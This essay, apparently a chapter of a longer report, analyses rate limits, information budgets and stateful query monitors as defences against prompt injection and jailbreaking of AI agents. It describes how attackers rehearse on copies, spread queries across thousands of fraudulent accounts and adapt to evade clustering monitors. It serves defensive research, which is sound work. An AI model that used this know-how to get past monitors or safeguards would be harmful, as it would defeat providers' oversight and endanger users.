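An attacker who rehearses on their own copy of the agent doesn't need outgoing messages from the victim's agent for feedback. They could use the copy to perfect an instruction to delete files, then send it to the victim once. But rehearsal wouldn't get them past a ban on emailing strangers if software outside the model enforces it.

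Limiting whom an agent can contact interferes with some jobs more than others. An agent that summarises documents may never need to contact anybody, and one that manages a family's calendar could work with a short list of contacts. A customer service agent has to write to strangers, and any reply could give an attacker feedback. Its developer can't stop those replies, but can deny the agent access to other customers' records so that a successful attack would expose less data.

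## Do rate limits hold an attacker back?

A customer service agent has to keep answering strangers, but its developer can limit how many answers each one gets. The developer can decide how much risk to accept, then use the bounds on what an attacker can achieve with a given number of queries to calculate how many to allow.

### From a tolerated risk to a limit

Let r be the highest probability of a successful attack that the developer will accept. If all failures look alike, the attacker's chance of success is at most q · p0, so the developer can allow

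q = r / p0

attempts. If each query returns one of m answers, and each answer might be as informative as possible, the chance is at most m^q · p0. The developer can then allow only

q = log(r / p0) / log m

answers before the attacker's final attempt.

When p0 is one in a million and the tolerated risk is 1%, the blind-search bound allows 10,000 attempts, while the counting bound allows only 13 yes-or-no answers. A limit of 1,000 queries would be ten times stricter than necessary if failures revealed nothing, but would give no protection if every answer were fully informative. The developer can't tell which case applies without knowing how much each outcome reveals.

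| p0 | Attempts allowed if all failures look alike | Yes-or-no answers allowed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0 |

Both columns are for a 1% risk. Published success rates put current agents near the bottom of the table. At the 0.07% success rate against Claude Fable 5.1, attackers could make only 14 attempts before the risk exceeded 1%, even if they learned nothing from failures. The limit would be lower if they used the best prompt instead of an average one.

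A 1% risk per target may also be too high. If attackers used up the limit against each of 10,000 users, about 100 users would become victims. To reduce the expected number of victims to one, the developer would have to divide the limit by 100. Dziemian and colleagues similarly warn that low success rates matter when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

### Limits that engineers can calculate

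Engineers already set limits this way for some systems. QUIC, a protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, divides data into packets and adds an authentication tag to each. TLS closes a connection after one bad tag, but QUIC ignores the packet and keeps the connection open, because otherwise anyone who could send a forged packet could end the connection. That lets an attacker keep guessing, so the Internet Engineering Task Force standard *Using TLS to Secure QUIC* limits how many packets may fail authentication.

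The standard aims to keep an attacker's advantage below 2^−57, or about one in 10^17. For AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, with a 128-bit key, the chance that any of v forged packets gets through is at most about

v · l / 2^121,

where l is the length of a packet in 16-byte blocks. The largest packets have 2^12 blocks, so the limit is 2^52 failures, or about 4.5 million billion. This is the blind-search bound with a p0 of 2^−109. An attacker who sent a million forgeries a second would need more than 140 years to reach the limit. The count covers the whole connection, so changing the encryption key doesn't reset it.

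The limits for two other ciphers are much lower, at 2^36 failures for ChaCha20-Poly1305 and 2^21.5 (about three million) for AES-CCM. Once a connection exceeds its limit, the IETF requires the software to close it. An attacker sending a thousand forgeries a second could shut down an AES-CCM connection in about 50 minutes.

Login systems have lower limits because the secrets are shorter. NIST's digital identity guidelines allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator, on one account. The service must then disable that authenticator. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of restoring a locked account. With 100 guesses, an attacker has about one chance in 10,000 of finding a random six-digit code. For a PIN that unlocks a key stored on a device, the limit is ten, which gives an attacker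 one chance in 1,000 of guessing four random digits.

NIST's rules for fingerprint and face recognition slow an attacker down before stopping them. The system may wrongly match at most one attempt in 10,000. After five consecutive failures, it must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must turn off biometric login. Both failure limits double, to 10 and 100, if the system can detect fakes such as photographs.

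NIST's limit of 100 applies to consecutive failures, and NIST recommends resetting the count after a successful login, so an attacker can make more than 100 guesses in total. Suppose the real user logs in once a day, and an attacker who already has the password tries 99 six-digit codes between logins. The attacker makes about 36,000 guesses in a year and has a 3.5% chance of getting one right.

These calculations are possible because designers choose the length of a tag or a code, so they know p0. The attacker also learns almost nothing from a wrong guess that would improve the next one, and can't practise elsewhere, because the connection's keys and the user's code exist only in the system under attack and on the user's device. Honest users rarely fail a hundred times in a row.

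An agent's developer can't rely on rate limits to hold an attacker back. To show with 95% confidence that even one particular prompt works less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need to run it about three million times without a success.

A low query limit may do little to protect a weak model, though it can help more with a resistant one. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), an automated jailbreak succeeded against five open-source models 84.4% of the time on average when it had ten queries, and 86.8% of the time when it had 40. Against the more resistant Claude Haiku 5.5, the same method succeeded 14% of the time with five queries and 31% with 40.

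### What should the limit count?

A developer can limit queries per account or per target, either within a set period or in total. The limit can cover all queries or only those the agent refuses.

| Limit | How an attacker might get around it | Honest people it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Per account | Use more accounts | Heavy users |
| Per target | Practise on a copy | Anyone else trying to reach the target |
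| Per hour or day | Keep going for longer | People with urgent or bursty work |
| Over a lifetime | Start again under a new identity | Long-standing customers |
| On refusals only | Learn from replies that aren't refusals | People whose work looks suspicious |

An hourly or daily query limit only slows an attacker down. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where Kaneko and Baldwin work, suggests deciding on such limits and on what each reply discloses together. If a reply can leak at most I bits at any stage of an attack, and the provider allows N queries an hour, an attacker can gain at most N · I bits an hour. With Kaneko and Baldwin's round figures and a limit of 50 queries a day, an attack would take about 20 days if attackers saw only text, two days if they also saw token probabilities, and perhaps one day if they saw the full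 reasoning.

An outsider who plants instructions in emails may have no account to limit. The limit then has to apply to the target, for example by having the agent read only 20 messages a day from unknown senders. It must cover all unknown senders together, because one person can write from many addresses. But then anybody could block honest strangers by sending 20 junk messages each morning. NIST raises the same concern about logins, where an attacker can lock out the real user by deliberately failing to log in.

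Limiting only refusals is easier on honest users and can, in theory, be powerful. Suppose a filter either passes or blocks each request, the attacker learns nothing else, and the provider stops the attacker after a fixed number of blocks. With p0 at one in a million and a tolerated risk of 1%, the provider could allow 9,999 queries if it stopped the attacker at the first block, 140 if at the second, and 39 if at the third. Without a limit on blocks, it could allow only 13. A lower limit allows more queries because it leaves fewer possible histories of passes and blocks. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate algorithm stops after a few yeses for the same reason.

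An attacker can also learn from an agent's ordinary replies. Safety filters flagged few of the exchanges in Glukhov and colleagues' attacks, so a limit on refusals would have allowed many of them. An agent that ignores an instruction hidden in an email issues no refusal to count. If a filter wrongly blocks one honest request in 1,000, someone who makes 50 requests a day gets a false block about every 20 days, so a provider could hardly close accounts after a single block.

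### Limiting bits and actions

*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that limits bits of information instead of the number of queries. One language model plans the agent's actions but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which can't take actions, reads it for the planner. When the planner needs a fact from the text, such as whether an email contains an invoice, the second model has to choose its answer from a fixed list. Ordinary software then deducts the capacity of that answer, one bit for a yes or no, from a budget β. Failed queries and denied actions can also pass information to the planner, so the software deducts for those from a second budget, σ.

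Because of these budgets, an attacker's text can select among at most

2^(β+σ)

different sequences of observable actions, provided everything the attacker doesn't control stays the same. A computer has checked the proof. With ten bits in total, the attacker has at most 1,024 sequences to choose from, however long the malicious email is. This budget limits what passes from the attacker to the agent, whereas leakage passes from the agent to the attacker, but the counting argument is the same.

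*Trident* also limits the actions themselves. In one example, the agent may make a single payment of at most $5,000 to a vendor already on file. Once it has paid, a second malicious email can't trigger another payment without the user's approval. A limit on payments still works against an attacker who perfected the email elsewhere, whereas a limit on emails may not. On 45 tasks that rely on untrusted content, the agent completed 54% to 74% while under attack, depending on the language model.

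### One attacker with thousands of accounts

Per-account limits work only if an attacker has few accounts. The best evidence of how many a determined organisation can get comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

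As the campaigns grew, operators affiliated with Alibaba exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude between May and July, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool.

Most of these queries were meant to copy Claude's abilities, which takes far more data than finding one working prompt. But one company also used Claude as an oracle, sending over 12,000 requests that each tried a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. With a lifetime limit of 100 queries per account, the company would have needed about 120 accounts to send those requests.

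The UK AI Security Institute's attack on a strong classifier took about 660,000 queries. The Alibaba accounts peaked at no more than about 860 exchanges per account per day. At that rate, one account would need more than two years to send 660,000 queries, while the whole pool would need about five hours. But a provider would probably have closed ordinary accounts long before they finished.

A limit per person or organisation would be much harder to evade, but the provider has to know who is behind each account. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts instead of banning them one at a time. Stolen credentials complicate such a limit because the attacker's queries count against a real customer.

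Price also limits how many queries an attacker can make. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says this number depends on the attacker's money, the provider's controls and the attacker's skill at evading them. Lenhard's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) found resellers advertising American models at up to 97.8% below the official price. Dekker's *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (2026) describes a seller who charges six cents on the dollar, and explains that pooling free accounts also bypasses per-account limits. If a query costs one cent at the official price, 10,000 attempts cost $100, or $2.20 at the largest discount. Falling prices weaken a limit that relies on cost, but not a limit on the number of queries.

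### Practising where the limit doesn't apply

An attacker can also develop most of an attack before sending anything to the target. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can limit queries to it. On a hosted service, the attacker can practise under their own account, so the victim's limit covers only the final attempts. If practice produces a prompt that works half the time on the victim's agent, the attacker has a 50% chance of success even with a limit of one attempt.

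In the competition's transfer tests, attacks that broke the open-weight Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to break a robust agent may therefore have to practise on the model that agent runs on, where the provider can count and limit the queries.

Rate limits work best when the target holds something that exists nowhere else. An attacker can practice on a copy of an agent to learn how to ask for a six-digit code in the victim's mailbox, but the copy doesn't contain the code. If the real agent will only confirm or reject guesses, a limit of ten guesses gives the attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the code. An agent with a company's private instructions, tools and filters is also harder to copy for practice than a public chatbot, although the attacker may need to match only the parts that affect the attack.

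A rate limit that can't stop an attack can still slow it enough to matter. An attacker who needs 10,000 queries and can make only 50 a day needs 200 days. If the developer updates the agent every month, some of what the attacker has learned may stop being true. The provider also has longer to notice the attack, and an attacker with other options may decide that a slower attack isn't worth the trouble. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities after safeguards made its attacks less effective. Its staff moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Zhipu was hindered by safeguards rather than a rate limit, but the case shows that making attacks harder can protect one target while sending the attacker to another.

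### Heavy users and safety testers

The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first report averaged so few exchanges that a lifetime limit low enough to stop them would also cut off many honest customers. A programmer's agent can make hundreds of model requests a day, and a company may run many agents on one account. Higher limits for established customers would help them, but would also make their credentials more valuable to thieves.

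Safety testers have a harder problem because their work looks like an attack. Gray Swan's coding test uses 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 for each model. At 100 queries a day, the test would take 80 days, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. A limit on refusals would stop testers soonest on the most robust models, which refuse most of their attempts. Showing that even one attack works less than once in 1,000 tries takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

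A provider can exempt testers it trusts. The UK AI Security Institute's accounts, for example, were exempt from bans. Independent researchers without such an arrangement would have to test less or split their work across several accounts, as an attacker would.

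## Can watching query patterns catch the attacker?

A rate limit caps the number of queries an attacker can send, regardless of their content. Someone tuning a prompt usually sends many versions of the same request, because a version that almost worked is the best starting point for the next. Most versions fail, so the provider sees a long run of similar queries and refuses most of them. Honest users also repeat similar queries and get refusals, but they seldom do so many of both at once.

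A filter that judges each query alone can't recognise such a run. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, describe such a filter as stateless, because its decision depends only on the current query, x_t:

decision = C(x_t).

A stateful monitor also uses a record, S, of what came before:

decision = C(x_t, S_(t−1)),

and then adds the new query to the record. According to Sabolić and colleagues, the filters that AI companies use against jailbreaks today are mainly stateless. The attacker remembers the whole search, and the filter remembers none of it.

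To build a stateful monitor, a provider has to choose which queries count as similar, whose queries to pool, how long to keep them and what to do after a detection. Two prompts can be similar in wording or only in meaning. Pooling queries by account is simple, but an attacker with a thousand accounts then looks like a thousand unrelated users. A longer history can catch a more patient attacker, but it takes more computation to search and contains more of what customers typed. After a detection, the provider can reject the query, close the account, ask a person to review it or send a misleading reply.

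Monitoring queries can't catch an attacker who searches for a working attack elsewhere, such as on an open-weight model. If an outsider plants emails, they reach the provider through many victims' agents, so only the provider could connect them. But similarity alone wouldn't be enough to identify an attack, because newsletters also arrive as nearly identical text in thousands of inboxes.

### Detectors for image classifiers

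Researchers first built these monitors to protect image classifiers. An attacker who sees only labels has to send thousands of nearly identical images, so the detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) keeps each account's recent queries and compares every new image with the 50 most similar earlier ones. It measures similarity with a neural network trained to recognise images that look alike, such as a photograph and a slightly rotated copy. If the new image is too close to the others, the provider closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of a standard collection of ordinary images.

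Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered many detections, and the attacker would need a new account after each detection. The first attack averaged about 14,700 queries and 288 detections, and the second about 325,000 queries and 6,377 detections. Both triggered one detection for every 51 queries, which is the highest rate the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison and starts over after each detection.

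Chen and colleagues then designed attacks to evade their own detector. The best one succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, so an attacker would still use up about 100 accounts to fool the classifier about one image. They estimated that an attack that avoided detection entirely with a single account would take more than a year if the provider kept every query for 100 hours. If the provider kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attack would cost about $1,500 at Google's image classification prices at the time, compared with $20 without the detector.

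*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) pooled all users' queries so that changing accounts wouldn't help an attacker. Comparing one image directly with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on their server, so Blacklight reduces each image to about 50 short codes and looks for earlier images that share many of them. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. When it rejected each suspicious query instead of closing the account, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 2% of the same attacks' queries, so attackers who continued after being detected still succeeded at least 78% of the time.

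These results didn't hold up against attackers who adapted, as *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports. Lee, Fang and Chang explain in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) that adapted attacks force the defender to treat less similar images as a match, which flags more innocent ones.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved an upper limit on how many attack queries a similarity detector can catch at a given false-positive rate (the share of innocent queries it flags). The limit is loose and becomes restrictive only when an attack's images differ about as much as unrelated photographs do. In tests on up to a million images, they also found that catching more attack queries always meant flagging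 more innocent ones. This is almost inevitable when the defender can adjust only how similar two images must be to be flagged.

A detector can do better if it also looks for signs that each query depends on the answer to the last one, as an adaptive attacker's queries do. Stills from a security camera are as alike as the images in an attack, but the classifier's answers don't affect which still comes next. Lee and colleagues' detector therefore picks out similar queries first, then checks whether the classifier's scores for them are related over time. In one test, it caught every attack sequence and wrongly flagged 6% of innocent ones, while an earlier detector caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 42% of innocent sequences.

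### What a refusal costs the attacker

Studies of attacks usually report the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure when the target is a security filter. Uploading a harmless picture to a social network costs almost nothing, whereas uploading one that the filter flags may cost the attacker the account. They propose

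cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged, the extra cost of a flagged one, is much larger.

Existing attacks do badly on this measure because the filter would flag between 50% and 84% of their queries. One typical attack took 1,752 queries, of which 953 would be flagged. Suppose each query costs 0.15 cents and each flag costs the attacker a $1 account. The attacker would then spend less than $3 on queries and $953 on accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that attackers can cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 by making more unflagged queries. In the most extreme case, the attack needed up to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, which would be worthwhile only if a flag cost about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

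The UK AI Security Institute made its 660,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans. Without that exemption, if a filter flagged half of the queries and the provider closed each account after ten flags, the attack would use up 33,000 accounts, more than the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's first report on distillation.

Being flagged hurts an attacker much less in a prompt injection, because the account that triggers the filter belongs to the victim, and closing it would punish the victim instead. The provider could block the sender or website, but a new email address is usually cheaper than a new paid account.

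### Grouping prompts by meaning

Similarity is harder to judge in language than in images. An attacker can phrase the same request in many ways, and thousands of honest people may ask nearly the same question in the week before an exam. A prompt monitor therefore has to detect groups of similar queries and also determine whether each group is harmful.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an early monitor that looked for harmful groups among many separate conversations. Attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions could still often evade it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a faster version for live traffic. They cite a case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty targets by giving it small tasks that looked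 defensive. Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

Their monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. An embedding model then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which the monitor uses to group it with similar requests from any account. If a request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse. This review is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

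Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks in innocent traffic to test a monitor that pools evidence across conversations. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of innocent conversations. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. Pooling helps, but it helps less as innocent traffic grows, and a real provider has far more of it than either test did.

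Six testers, who could see exactly how the monitor worked, also spent two months attacking successive versions of it. The monitor surprised the researchers by catching ordinary jailbreaks too, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested the same design against automated prompt tuning. The attacker could see only whether the filter blocked each query, and tried to get 35 harmful requests past it. Once a group of similar queries reached a set size, a second language model judged the group. If it found an attack, the system blocked any later query that fell into that group.

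| Attack | Queries allowed per request | Success against a stateless filter | Success against the stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |

The UK AI Security Institute developed the first attack. The second, PAIR, uses a language model to revise its prompt after each result. Attackers who adapted to the grouping regained success rates of up to 100%.

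The monitor worked against the original attacks because, once it had blocked a group, it refused every further query in that group, whatever the wording. The attacker could still see the refusals, but they carried no information about which wording would pass the filter.

The percentages in the table come from runs with no innocent traffic. A request counted as a success if the filter let it through, whether or not a model would have answered it. Even if the 35 requests with no successes were a random sample, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

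The four monitors make different choices:

| Monitor | What counts as similar | Whose queries it pools | What it keeps | What follows a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Images that look alike | One account's | Recent queries, for a set time or number | The provider closes the account, at once or later |
| Blacklight | Images that share many codes | Everyone's | Codes, for a day or two | It rejects the query |
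| Brown and colleagues | Requests with related meanings | Everyone's | Group averages and suspicious requests | It refuses the request |
| Sabolić and colleagues | Prompts with related meanings | Everyone's | Groups of queries | It blocks the whole group |

### How many innocent people get flagged?

A false-positive rate of 1.47% sounds low, but almost everybody using an AI service is innocent. Suppose a provider handles ten million conversations a day and 100 of them belong to attackers. If a monitor flags 66% of the attackers' conversations and 1.47% of the rest, it flags 66 attack conversations and about 147,000 innocent ones. (Brown and colleagues' figure of 65.8% is for whole campaigns, so this is only an illustration.)

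In general, the chance that a flagged conversation belongs to an attacker is

π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f),

where π is the share of conversations that belong to attackers, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. In this example it is about 1 in 2,200. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 150,000.

Human reviewers could separate the attackers from honest users, but if each conversation took five minutes to review, the provider would need about 1,500 reviewers working eight hours a day. An honest user who has ten conversations a day would be wrongly flagged about once a week.

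Counting flags instead of acting on each one helps a great deal in theory. That user has about 300 conversations a month and gets four or five false flags on average. If these were independent, the chance of 20 or more in a month would be about one in 30 million. An attacker whose queries were flagged half the time would reach 20 after about 40 queries. But false flags aren't independent. A toxicologist, or someone who tests companies' defences for a living, may get several every working day. The attacker can also spread the flags across accounts.

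### What AI companies say they do

Companies say they combine automatic detection, human review and bans. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff then examine them in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones.

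OpenAI sets thresholds for suspicious activity on its most capable cybersecurity models. Its *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access if activity exceeds a threshold, and that this will occasionally affect legitimate security research. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can contact support before a seven-day period ends.

OpenAI can also restrict users without banning them. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model has been trained so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another safeguard, safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence. These measures mostly follow one person over time, so they would catch somebody tuning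 a prompt from one account more easily than somebody using a thousand accounts.

A provider can also periodically group its stored conversations and have staff look for suspicious groups. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations to study how people use Claude. Brown and colleagues consider regrouping everything too slow and expensive for live monitoring, but an offline search can find the accounts behind an attack afterwards.

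Anthropic's reported account bans rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These figures are not a count of attackers, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service as reasons for a ban.

They don't give a false-positive rate either. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. In the previous six months, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The bans overturned in the first half of 2026 were only 0.4% of all bans in that period, but most people who lost an account never appealed. Some were presumably running fake accounts, and others may have switched to a competitor.

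### Privacy and guilt by association

A stateful monitor has to keep a record of users' queries. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid keeping users' images longer than necessary, so their detector stores 256 numbers for each image instead of the image itself. Blacklight stores codes that are designed to be hard to reverse.

Monitors for language models need more data. The second model in Brown and colleagues' design reads text from several customers' conversations side by side, and an agent's transcript may contain emails, source code or medical records. Some business customers pay for the provider to keep none of their data. For these customers, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests and can still limit access once they exceed a threshold. A running count of flags takes much less storage than the conversations, but the provider can't use it to tell whether two unrelated customers sent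 the same prompt.

Blocking a whole group also affects honest users because, as Sabolić and colleagues point out, every new query assigned to that group is refused, no matter who sent it. An honest user has no mistake to correct, and the provider could hardly explain the refusal without describing strangers' queries. As with a query auditor that pools everyone's history, the refusal may also reveal that somebody else has asked about the same thing.

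A company can reduce this harm by giving OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users. OpenAI may then suspend only the user responsible instead of cutting off the whole company. The identifiers make innocent users less likely to be wrongly suspended, but they also let OpenAI track each user individually.

### Banning now or later

A ban is also an observable outcome. An attacker whose account is closed after a particular query learns something about what the monitor flags. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker probing their detector efficiently would learn about 5.6 bits per account, using about 68 queries on each. They expected the attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough to evade it.

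The provider can reduce how much a ban's timing reveals by delaying the ban. Suppose no account makes more than 2^20 queries, or about a million. An immediate ban could come after any of them, so its timing could reveal up to 20 bits. If the provider closes accounts only when their total number of queries reaches a power of two, a ban can come at only 21 points, and its timing reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. But an attacker may then get up to twice as many queries from each account.

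| When the provider closes the account | Most a ban's timing can reveal | Extra queries the attacker may get | Accounts needed for the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 bits | None | 97 |
| At the next of a series of totals, each 10% above the last | 6.7 bits | 10% | 88 |
| At the next power of two | 4.4 bits | 100% | About 49 |

Small delays seem the better bargain here, since they remove most of the information and give away few queries.

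Delay is riskier with an agent because any of the extra queries could do the damage. At the 0.07% success rate against Claude Fable 5.1, another 100 attempts would give an attacker about a 7% chance of success, even if they learned nothing from them. A provider could block suspicious queries at once and delay only the ban. It could also suspend the agent's ability to send messages or make payments while somebody reviews the account, although the attacker would probably notice.

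A delay also gives a reviewer time to catch a mistake before an honest customer loses access. OpenAI says that human review and warnings come before a suspension when it can identify the individual user. A warning gives an innocent user the chance to explain, but it also alerts an attacker, who can then move to another account.
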